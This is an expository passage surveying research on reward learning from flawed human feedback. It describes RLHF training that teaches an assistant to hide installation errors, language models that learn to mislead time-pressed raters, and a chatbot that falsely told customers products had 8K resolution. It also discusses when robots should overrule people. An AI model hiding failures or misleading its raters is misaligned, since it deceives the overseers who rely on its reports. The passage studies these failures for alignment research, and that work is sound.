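Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant that installs software. It first installs a graphics card driver, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming the card. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with an option that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the reward drops by a further r because the user dislikes having failures hidden.

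The rater sees only the log. If it reports the driver and nothing else, either the assistant stopped there, for a return of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a return of −4 − r. Let h be the probability she gives to a hidden failure. The silent log is then worth 1 − h × (5 + r) to her, while a log with an open failure is worth −4. The silent log looks better whenever

h < 5/(5 + r)

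With r = 1, openly reporting errors is the better policy for the assistant only if she is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The table gives average returns for r = 1 in two cases. In case 1, CUDA installs successfully half the time and h is 50%. In case 2, it installs successfully 10% of the time and h is 90%.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | Case 1: true return | Case 1: as it looks | Case 2: true return | Case 2: as it looks |
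|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |

In case 1, the assistant should try to install CUDA and report any errors, but it learns to hide them because that looks better to the rater. In case 2, the installation will probably fail, so the assistant should stop. But stopping leaves no output in the log, and this suspicious rater scores that very low. The assistant instead learns to attempt the installation and let the log show the failure, which proves that it hid nothing.

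When the chance of success is below one third, stopping is best, but trying with the errors hidden looks better to the rater however suspicious she is. Stopping always leaves the silent log, while trying with the errors hidden leaves that log only after a failure and otherwise shows her a successful installation.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define an error for each of the two failures. The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return falls short of the true return, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging each error over the trajectories that a policy produces makes it possible to compare the policy with a reference policy.

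A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a larger average overestimation error than the reference policy and also looks better to the rater. In case 1, hiding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. Under this definition, it is enough that training favours behaviour that leaves the rater with a false belief, whether or not the AI intends anything.

A policy shows overjustification if it has a smaller average underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower true return. In case 2, the assistant removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers the true return by 3.5. Keeping people informed is usually good, and it becomes a fault only when it lowers the true return too much. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to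 do next.

Their main theorem assumes deterministic observations. Take a policy that is truly optimal but not optimal under the return function that standard RLHF infers, and another for which the reverse holds. Relative to the first policy, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on a simple identity:

average apparent return = average true return + average overestimation − average underestimation

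Moving from the truly best policy to the apparently best one raises the apparent return and lowers the true return. Overestimation must therefore rise or underestimation must fall. The theorem doesn't specify the size of either change, which could be trivial in a given task. With unlimited comparisons, a noisy rater who sees everything causes neither failure, because her apparent and true returns are the same.

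### What a model of the rater's belief repairs

If developers knew the rater's belief, they could fit the second formula instead of the first. Whether this is enough depends on the task. In another of the paper's examples, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Adding NumPy is worth 5 if it succeeds and -1 if it fails. By default the installer reports only failures. A verbose setting also reports success, but the user dislikes the long log it produces, so a success with this setting is worth 4.

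Suppose NumPy installs successfully half the time. On average, a quiet installation is worth 2 more than stopping after Python and a verbose one is worth 1.5 more, so the assistant should install NumPy quietly. But a quiet success leaves the same log as stopping, and the standard fit never leads to the quiet installation. If a rater who sees that log thinks there is a 90% chance that it came from a quiet success, she will train the assistant to stop and take credit for work it hasn't done. If she thinks the chance is 10%, she will train it to use the verbose setting.

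A fit that includes the rater's belief recovers the correct value of quiet success. Developers can first calculate the value of stopping from logs that have only one explanation. Comparing an empty log with one where NumPy failed because Python was missing shows that a failure lowers the value by 1. Adding 1 to the value of a log where Python installed and NumPy then failed gives the value of installing Python and stopping. If the rater gives quiet success a 10% chance, she rates the ambiguous log 0.5 higher than this. Quiet success must therefore be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 more than stopping.

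The developers need the right value for her belief. If they assumed 20% when it was really 10%, they would infer that quiet success was worth only 2.5, and the assistant would go back to the verbose setting. Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback is sufficient to determine the return function, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred returns. But the size of the effect depends on what the rater believes. Here the developers divide by the probability she gives to quiet success, so the lower that probability is, the more a mistake about it changes the result. If she never considers quiet success, her ratings contain no information about it, just as Alice's proxy contained none about lava.

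### What no amount of feedback can settle

In the CUDA example, even a perfect model of the rater's belief is not enough to identify her return function. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off its error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely when she sees that log, her rating reflects only their average value. Success actually adds 10 in both cases, but she would rate every pair of logs the same way if it added 110 with the messages off and −90 with them on. An AI trained on that second return function would switch off the error messages, and more comparisons of this kind would not rule that function out.

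Feedback determines the return function up to a constant and what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of all the changes to the return function that average to zero under every belief the rater might form, and that could also come from giving each state of the world its own reward. In the NumPy example the ambiguity is zero because the reward for each state also shows up in other logs. This result therefore depends heavily on the requirement that returns come from state rewards, which real preferences may not satisfy.

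Noisy observations do less harm than observations that make two different events look identical. If every trajectory gives the rater a distinguishable mix of observations, and she reasons by Bayes' rule without ruling anything out in advance, her choices determine the return function. This holds even if the developers don't know what she observed each time. So random error can enter through the rater's observations as well as her choices, and developers can in principle correct for both.

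Better instructions don't help raters distinguish two events that look the same to them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) considers a judge who marks worked solutions by reading only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. Each answer can come with valid or flawed reasoning, so there are 20 possible solutions, but the judge sees only ten different answers. A longer marking scheme that still refers only to the answer can't help the judge tell a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer.

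Ambiguity can also make a belief model harmful. In one of Lang and colleagues' constructed cases, some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly would lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. As a small check of the mathematics, they gave a learning algorithm the exact choice probabilities of a simulated rater in four versions of the software examples. The standard fit produced the wrong policy in all four. The fit with the rater's belief produced the right policy in both NumPy versions, as the theory predicts, and in one of the two CUDA versions. Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, since the feedback there was also ambiguous.

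### What developers would have to know

A belief over whole trajectories is an unrealistic description of what goes on in a rater's head. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of a limited number of features. The true return of a trajectory is then

sum over features of (how far the feature is present × its weight)

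and the rater's evaluation is

sum over features of (how far she believes it is present × its weight)

In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters watching a video rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. The feature "ball grasped" was absent, but the raters believed it was present. If developers know what the raters believed, they can attribute the reward to grasping the ball and not to holding a hand in front of it.

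This version also applies when nothing is hidden from the rater. She may see a whole mathematical proof and still misjudge whether it is correct. In both cases, the formula depends on the difference between the features a trajectory has and the features she believes it has.

To infer the weights, developers must know which features the rater cares about, how far each is present in any trajectory, and what she believes on seeing any observation. Her beliefs must also vary enough for developers to tell the weights apart. Suppose a rater always assumes that a readable program works and that an unreadable one doesn't. Developers can then infer the combined weight of readability and correctness from her evaluations, but not how it divides between them. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no such ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that the rater's beliefs about different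 observations can be combined to give every mix of features that the environment allows.

Developers who had all this information could often tell the rater that the hand had missed the ball. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features she uses, so they accept a substitute model if it is complete and can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. Developers would then not need to list the rater's features, but a linear translation from the foundation model's features to hers would have to exist, and it would also have to reproduce her beliefs about each observation, including the mistaken ones. The work is theoretical, and they present this proposal as preliminary.

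Lang and colleagues mention two alternatives that avoid modelling the rater. Developers could pay for a few ratings based on full information and mix them with many cheaper ones, or the rater could ask the AI what it did. Asking is difficult because someone must reward the AI for answering truthfully. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a checker who can observe the truth from one who must infer it, and points out that when the checker is fallible, the reward may differ substantially from a reward for honest answers.

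### Raters under time pressure

Studies with real or simulated raters support parts of this theory, but none discussed here varies both what raters can see and how carefully they rate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people with limited time. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. The readers had the passage, an AI's answer, and the AI's argument for that answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

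The researchers compared outputs from small language models before and after RLHF. Correctness barely improved, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. The last column of the table covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

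| Task | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Carelessness alone does not explain these raters' errors. They used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after RLHF. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They were also paid more for correct judgements. Someone guessing between two answers is wrong half the time, but the raters in the first row were wrong 58.5% of the time, and their errors leaned towards what the AI was arguing for.

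Training can have this effect only if raters' mistakes depend on the output. If raters err at random, no kind of answer gets more undeserved approval than another, so the AI has nothing to exploit. But after RLHF, some programs passed every test the raters wrote and still failed the full set. Raters who saw a program pass all their tests had good reason to approve it.

Strictly speaking, these raters had access to all the information, but they lacked time to check it. The correct answers to the questions came from people who read the same passages without a time limit. The study therefore shows that errors can be systematic even when people try hard, but it doesn't isolate the effect of missing information.

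In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) criticize the training itself. They examined the code and found that the reward models for question answering never received the passage. In about 86–88% of cases, the AI received too little of the passage to work out the answer. Training therefore had little way to reward correctness, and the AI was left mainly to learn persuasive arguments. Wen told them that the human judges in earlier work had not had the full passage either, but Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

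When they repeated one of the question-answering experiments with the full text, a newer language model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they restored the original cuts to the text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone don't account for the original result. They did not repeat the human part of the study, so their criticism casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, and much less on the finding that people short of time accept persuasive wrong answers. The original set-up is also an unplanned case of partial observability, because the reward model judged answers without the full text.

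### Changing what the rater knows

A cleaner test keeps the rater the same and changes only the information the rater has. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with simulated customers who ask a chatbot what to buy. The chatbot can see a table of three products' features, but the customer can't. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 for a suitable television when another was available for $400 gives 0.8.

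When the simulated customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training increased their satisfaction but drove their true utility below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. When the customers rated it after seeing a simulated outcome of their purchase, both satisfaction and true utility rose. The same language model played the customer in both conditions, so the improvement came from the added information and not from a more reliable rater.

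The theory of Lang and colleagues doesn't cover this, because it assumes that an AI affects what the rater observes only by changing the state of the world. A chatbot can also change her belief directly by telling her something false. Liang and colleagues remove the reward for doing so by simulating the outcome without reference to what the chatbot said. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the customer expect a better outcome. In their online study, people fared better and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained this way. However, these people used only the finished chatbots, and the ratings used in training came from a language model.

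*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which raters' preferences depended significantly on how capable they believed the AI to be, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. Someone who always picks the path she thinks is best may reject a narrow path along a ledge for a robot she thinks is clumsy, but choose it for a skilled one. The standard fit would attribute her choice to a dislike of ledges or to noise. The study supports including beliefs in the model of the rater, but it doesn't show how much error hidden events cause, because it examined what raters expect of an AI rather than events hidden from them.

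## Can behaviour alone reveal which kind of error a person made?

Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may falsely believe that it works, which is a case of partial observability. She may have picked up the wrong pill, which is a slip, or she may want the drug for its side effects, which is no error. If she takes it every day, a slip becomes a less likely explanation, but she could take it daily for years either because she believes in it or because she likes its side effects. To tell these two explanations apart, an observer has to make assumptions about people as well as observe their behaviour. Some of these assumptions do little harm when they are wrong, but others can reverse the inferred reward.

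### Counting the unknowns

Suppose Ben's forklift routes differ in minutes saved, crates scratched and litres of fuel burned. Each feature k has a true weight w_k, and Ben gives it an attention factor m_k between 0, where he ignores it, and 1, where he takes full account of it. Under the Boltzmann model, his choices between routes A and B then follow

log odds of A = sum over k of (β × m_k × w_k) × (amount of k on A − amount of k on B)

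An analyst who records enough choices can work out each product β × m_k × w_k, but not the individual values of β, m_k and w_k. With three features, she has three products and seven unknowns. The managers in this table all make the same choices.

| Manager | β | Attention to time, damage, fuel | True weights | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks most damage | 2 | 1, 0.25, 1 | 1, −1, −0.5 | 2, −0.5, −1 |
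| Minds damage little | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, −0.25, −0.5 | 2, −0.5, −1 |
| Is half attentive to everything | 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, −0.25, −0.5 | 2, −0.5, −1 |

An AI doesn't need to distinguish a manager who cares little about damage from one who pays half attention to everything. Noise and even inattention shrink every weight by the same factor, so the ratios between weights stay the same. Uneven inattention changes those ratios. For example, a route that saves a minute but scratches two crates is worth 0.5 to the manager who cares little about damage and −1 to a manager who overlooks most of the damage.

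Watching the same manager in a second warehouse adds three more products, but it also adds three more attention factors if he notices different things there. The extra data help only if the analyst knows that something stayed the same or how it changed. The formula also assumes that inattention reduces a feature's influence by the same factor every time, so it leaves out the earlier case in which Ben notices the scratches on some trips and misses them on others.

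### Any behaviour fits any reward

The problem extends beyond attention. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and oversights. They ask whether an observer who already knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could work out the reward function and the planner from that knowledge.

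Behaviour alone can't reveal the kind of error, because for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. One such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add, from an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever an AI then does, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the worst loss any policy could incur.

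The usual way to get around such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and find that some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. One is that Ben wants nothing and just acts as he does. Another is that he always wants to do exactly what he is doing. A third is that he always picks the option he likes least.

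Their argument works for any explanation of Ben that pairs a planner with a reward, including the right one. Applying the planner to the reward produces his behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the absurd explanations. So none of these can be much longer than the shortest explanation. The right explanation can also be reversed by changing the sign of Ben's reward and making the planner reverse any reward it receives before acting on it. The two changes cancel, so his behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a Ben who wants his crates intact from one who wants them scratched and is consistently wrong about how to scratch them.

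All this depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the right explanation is longer than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases has to include how strong each one is. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds when they hear the case for the other side. These arguments are suggestive, but the reversed reward is a problem even without them.

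The explanation that predicts behaviour most accurately can be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but small errors in the details of the plan may predict fewer days correctly.

Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from watching behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few minimal ones would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. Modest assumptions do seem to rule out the absurd cases. For example, if we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, then Ben doesn't secretly want scratched crates. He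 also doesn't merely want to do whatever he is doing, if we assume that what people want is more general than a list of their actions.

But these assumptions don't separate the manager who overlooks damage from the one who hardly minds it, because both are ordinary people. To tell them apart, the observer needs an assumption about what managers notice or what they value. In the experiments on estimating attention and β, the researchers had such an assumption because they used rewards they already knew.

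### Which wrong assumptions do little harm?

Any assumption about people will be somewhat wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises the practical question of how much of the error someone has to remove. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the fullest answer so far in their theoretical study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They use two standards for an inferred reward. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does, and the looser one only requires it to have the same best policies. The table gives their main results for an analyst with unlimited data.

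| What the analyst assumes | What is really the case | What the inferred reward is sure to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice with some β | Boltzmann choice with a different β | The ranking of every policy |
| Boltzmann choice | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often in every situation | The best policies |
| Boltzmann choice | In some situation, the best action is not the most frequent | Neither |
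| Perfect rationality | Anything else | Neither |
| Any of the standard models | The person has a different idea of where actions lead, or discounts the future differently | Neither |

A wrong β is harmless here because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. β may even vary with the reward, as when a person pursues some goals more carefully than others. The looser standard also allows for noise that differs considerably from what the Boltzmann model assumes. If a commuter takes the best road on 40% of mornings and two others on 35% and 25%, the model will misjudge how much better the best road is but still identify it as the best.

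The theorem doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues' finding that inference with a fixed β can be worse than no inference, because their simulated people had systematic biases rather than being Boltzmann choosers with a different β. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. When data are scarce, β determines how far the evidence moves the robot from its prior, so a β that is too high makes the robot overconfident. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about the choice of β in IRD, where the data are only one or two proxy rewards from a designer.

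The looser condition also shows which situations a missing variable affects. A commuter who leaves ice out of her construal violates the condition on icy mornings, so the analyst has no guarantee about those mornings, however well the model fits the dry ones.

A person who doesn't know about a danger may also misjudge the consequences of her actions. Suppose the commuter thinks there is a 5% chance of ice, and ice always causes a skid. The analyst knows from the commuter's summer driving that a safe trip on the ridge road is worth 3 to her, and from her winter choices that taking the road in winter, with the risk of a skid, is worth 2.5. To calculate the value she places on a skid, the analyst has to guess how likely she thinks one is.

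| Chance of a skid that the analyst thinks she has in mind | Inferred value of a skid |
|---|---|
| 1% | −47 |
| 5% (correct) | −7 |
| 10% | −2 |
| 20% | +0.5 |

An analyst who thinks she expects a skid one morning in five concludes that she slightly enjoys skidding.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. They prove that, however small the error about where actions lead, the analyst can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same holds for an error in the discount factor. A tiny error in a probability can have a large effect when the outcome is good or bad enough. Misjudging her belief by a hundredth of a percentage point shifts the value of the road by about 10 if the accident is worth −100,000. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean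 that every small error ruins the inference, but rare disasters have the small probabilities and large values that make such errors serious.

Even an analyst who knows exactly what a person believes may draw the wrong conclusion about a new place. At a 5% chance of skidding, the ridge road is worth 2.5 both to someone who values a safe trip at 3 and a skid at −7, and to a thrill-seeker who values them at 2 and 12. An analyst who has seen only mornings like this cannot tell the two people apart. If the chance of a skid rises to 20%, the road is worth 1 to the first person and 4 to the thrill-seeker, so an AI should choose the valley road, worth 2, only for the first. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects all the standard models whenever actions lead somewhere different in the new environment.

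Skalse and Abate's results on small errors in general look bleaker than Hong and colleagues' theorem. They had already concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measure error differently. Suppose a person with β = 1 values one option 0.01 more than another, and so picks it 50.25% of the time. If the analyst's model is off by half a percentage point, she may infer that the person values it 0.01 less. Hong and colleagues' squared error is then tiny, but the two options are ranked in the wrong order. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent to everything, and that it would be natural to exclude such people.

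None of these theorems covers partial observability directly. Skalse and Abate assume that everyone can see the whole state of the environment, and leave partial observability to future work. The commuter fits their framework because someone who ignores a risk behaves like someone who is wrong about where her actions lead. Ben's unseen scratches fit it less well, since they affect the value of a route without changing where the forklift goes.

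### Acting without settling the question

An AI may not need to know which explanation is right if it can find an action that is acceptable under all of them. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that most existing methods arbitrarily pick one of the rewards that fit the feedback (the feasible set) and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the action whose largest possible loss across this set is smallest, where the loss is how far the action falls short of the best one available.

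Suppose the developers know that Ben gives full attention to time and at least a quarter of his attention to damage. Using the products in the managers' table, they can work out that a scratched crate is as bad for him as a delay of between 0.25 and 1 minutes. A route that saves a minute and scratches one crate is therefore worth between 0 and 0.75 minutes, so the AI can take it without risk. If the route scratches two crates, it is worth between −1 and 0.5 minutes. The AI refuses it, because taking it could lose 1 minute while refusing it could lose only 0.5. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining loss of 0.5 the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task, and the developers can use it to judge whether they need to ask Ben more questions.

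This approach resembles the cautious planner in Lavaland, but the arbitrary constant that spoiled Hadfield-Menell's first attempt cancels out, because each loss is a difference between two returns under the same reward. The approach still requires an assumption about attention. If Ben might give damage only a tenth of his attention, a crate could be worth 2.5 minutes, and the AI has to refuse the one-crate route too. If he might give it none, the AI has to refuse any route that causes damage, however slight. If the developers wrongly assume that he sees everything, the feasible set leaves out his true reward and the guarantee no longer holds.

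### When looking takes effort

The economic theory of rational inattention treats noisy choice as a result of missing information, rather than as a separate error that looks similar. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that a person who always picks the option she believes is best, but must spend effort to learn about her options, will choose according to a version of the Boltzmann formula.

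Their decision-maker knows how often each situation arises, but not which one she is in. She can look into it as closely as she likes, at a price proportional to how much she reduces her uncertainty, measured by entropy. She decides how closely to look, then takes the option that seems best. An analyst who knows the real values will find that

P(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(β × value of a)

where p(a) is how often she takes option a across all situations, and β is 1 divided by the price of information. If the options look equally good before she investigates, every p(a) is the same and drops out, leaving the ordinary Boltzmann model. Each of her errors then comes from something she didn't find out, yet her choices are exactly those of someone who knew everything and chose unreliably. A low β may mean that she is careless or that the facts are expensive.

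When the options don't look equally good beforehand, a person's expectations bias her towards her usual choice. The table applies the formula to a commuter with β = 0.2, who values the ridge road at 3 when dry and −7 when icy, and the valley road always at 2.

| | Takes the ridge road when it is dry | Takes the ridge road when it is icy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Boltzmann noise, however common ice is | 55% | 14% |
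| Costly information, ice on 1% of mornings | 100% | 100% |
| Costly information, ice on 5% of mornings | 93% | 63% |
| Costly information, ice on 10% of mornings | 67% | 22% |
| Costly information, ice on 20% of mornings | 7% | 1% |

When ice is very rare, checking isn't worth the effort and she takes the ridge road every day. When ice is common, she mostly avoids the ridge road, even on dry mornings. The icy ridge road is 9 worse than the valley road, however often ice occurs. But an analyst who assumes ordinary noise with the same β will infer that it is 2.7 better in a winter with ice on 5% of mornings, and about 23 worse in a winter with ice on 20% of mornings.

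So the two sources of error overlap, and a Boltzmann pattern of choices isn't evidence that a person had all the facts. But the models still make different predictions. Under ordinary noise, a person's choices on an icy morning depend only on the options' values that day. When information takes effort to get, they also depend on how common ice has been. The models also differ when the analyst lists one option twice, for example by counting the valley road's two lanes separately. This raises the road's share of choices under ordinary noise, but a person who has to work for information and knows that the lanes are equivalent treats them as one option.

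Rational inattention doesn't cover dangers like Alice's lava, because a person won't look for something she has never thought of, however easy looking becomes. The theory therefore makes it harder to distinguish noise from inattention, but not from a failure to imagine the danger at all.

### When the robot is the one missing something

Sensible choices can also look like noise when the person sees a variable that the robot doesn't. Suppose route A saves Ben a minute, but on 30% of days its floor is wet, which makes it worse than route B by the equivalent of 3 minutes. Ben checks the floor and always takes the better route. The robot can't detect water, so it sees him take the faster route on 70% of days, apparently at random, and fits a β of 0.85.

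The robot might correct Ben's supposed carelessness by taking A every day. Compared with always taking B, it would then earn 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 a day, while a robot that copied Ben would earn 0.7. But if the floor were always dry and Ben were careless, overruling him would earn 1 and copying him 0.7. The robot has the same record in both cases, but it should copy Ben in the first and overrule him in the second.

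Daniel Filan asked Hadfield-Menell on AXRP whether an AI that sees an overseer do something apparently irrational can tell if the overseer is mistaken or the AI is missing a feature. Hadfield-Menell answered, "At least in some cases, no." A robot can discover that something in the world predicts what a person does, as a moisture sensor would predict Ben's choices, without learning whether the person cares about it. Hadfield-Menell imagined a pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts his own behaviour. It might be the anticipation of ice cream, which he wants, or the trigger for a tic that he doesn't enjoy and can't stop. He said observation can't distinguish the two without a further assumption about what counts as wanting something.

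Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a person who repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. The robot can obey or infer her preferences and act on its inference. They prove that if the robot's model of her is right, acting on its inference never does worse on average than blind obedience, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the person chose noisily among ten actions described by ten features.

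Milli and colleagues then gave the robot wrong models. A wrong β made no difference to a robot that used the maximum-likelihood estimate of the person's preferences, because it rescales the weights without changing which action is best, much as in Skalse and Abate's theorem. It did affect a robot that combined the person's orders with a prior, because the prior fixes the scale. Missing features did more damage. A robot that lacked them obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots more complex models, so that the robots err towards obedience.

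The results of Milli and colleagues also give a robot a way to suspect that it lacks a feature. Suppose three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the features the robot knows about. The middle action is never the single best, whatever weights the robot tries. If a person orders that action, a robot that only maximises its estimate of her reward will never choose it, and it may be missing whatever makes the action attractive. Milli and colleagues prove that a maximum-likelihood robot, with a suitable limit on the size of the weights, follows a person's first order whenever some set of weights makes the ordered action best. A robot about to disobey the first order therefore has reason to doubt its list of features, and should obey.

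Bobu and colleagues' robot treats a low fitted β as a similar warning, but a low β isn't enough to decide whether to overrule the person. It can result from carelessness, which is a reason to overrule them, or from a missing sensor, which is a reason not to. If the person's unseen reasons vary as random utility theory assumes, their choices contain no sign that a feature is missing.

Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that, in practice, a robot's deference should depend on how well its designers think they have identified the features that matter. He thought a self-driving car might reasonably overrule a passenger who grabs the wheel without following the traffic. Where the designers are less sure, he favoured the robot generally deferring for a long initial period. But deference only helps with features that the person can see. If Ben orders the robot down a route where neither of them can see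 the scratched crates, his order looks sensible to a robot that has inferred his preferences from his past choices.

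## How can attention and reliability be measured separately?

An analyst who sees only Ben's ordinary choices can recover only the product of his reliability, his attention and his true weight for each feature. To separate these three factors, she could change what Ben sees, model what he believes, watch him pursue a goal she already knows, track his eyes, time his answers, or ask him. Some of these methods can reveal a variable he overlooked, while others only reduce the noise.

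### Making the variable conspicuous

Suppose the warehouse puts a screen in the forklift that shows how many crates each route will scratch. The managers compared earlier all had the same products (2 for time, −0.5 for damage and −1 for fuel), but their choices differ once the screen is in place.

| Manager | Time | Damage | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked three quarters of the damage | 2 | −2 | −1 |
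| Minds damage little | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Gave everything half his attention | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Minds damage little, and becomes twice as reliable | 4 | −1 | −2 |

Drawing attention to one feature changes only that feature's product, while changing β multiplies every product by the same factor. In the top row, the product for damage is four times as large as before, so the analyst can infer that Ben used to give damage a quarter of his attention. This assumes that he now gives it his full attention and minds scratches as much as before.

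In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) report a test like this in a Californian grocery store. American shelf prices usually leave out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. For three weeks, the researchers added tags showing the price with tax to about 750 products. The tax was 7.375%, and no price changed. Shoppers who already allowed for the tax would have learned nothing new from the tags, but sales fell by about 8% relative to products and stores without them.

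The size of the fall indicates how much of the tax shoppers had been ignoring. For these products, a 1% rise in price reduced demand by about 1.6%, so shoppers who had ignored the tax completely should have bought about 12% less once they saw it. The actual fall was two thirds of that, so shoppers had been allowing for about a third of the tax. Most customers surveyed knew which goods the state taxed, which suggests that shoppers knew about the tax but overlooked it.

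An average of a third could mean that every shopper allowed for a third of the tax, or that a third of them allowed for all of it. The experiment also relies on the tags affecting sales only by informing shoppers. Tags would also lower sales if they made the tax seem unusually important or annoyed people.

The same test would work for a reward designer. In the earlier example, Alice wrote a proxy reward that ignored the lava on her map, and a robot that assumed she had an even chance of noticing it put the chance of harm at 29%. Suppose the robot now makes the lava flash red so that she notices it, and asks her to write the reward again. If she still ignores the lava, the chance of harm falls below 0.01%. If she adds a penalty, it rises only to 60%, because with β = 1 she would add an unnecessary penalty 27% of the time. If she adds a penalty on another map with flashing lava, the chance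 reaches 85%, because she is less likely to make the same slip twice. But Alice may take the flashing as a hint that somebody expects a penalty, and the robot would then mistake her compliance for a preference.

Surveys about products and journeys usually lack such a comparison, so Hess and colleagues could attribute much of the apparent inattention to people who cared less about an attribute. Asking respondents which attributes they ignored helps only partly, since someone who says "I ignored the price" may mean that it mattered little. An experiment that made the attribute more prominent would distinguish overlooking it from caring little about it, provided the researchers already knew which attribute to test.

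### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

An analyst who can't change what a person sees can treat the person's belief as another unknown and infer it along with the person's preferences. Evans and colleagues do this for simulated people looking for somewhere to eat. A smaller version with invented numbers makes the calculation easier to follow.

A diner can walk straight to a café, which is worth 3 to her, or go by way of a noodle shop. The shop is closed, though she may not know that. If she goes that way, she finds it closed and walks on to the café, and the longer trip is worth 1. If the shop were open, the trip would be worth 6 to someone who loves noodles and 1 to someone who doesn't care for them. The analyst considers two possible tastes, two possible beliefs (a 90% or a 10% chance that the shop is open) and two values of β (2 or 0.2), and starts by giving each of the eight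 possible diners the same probability.

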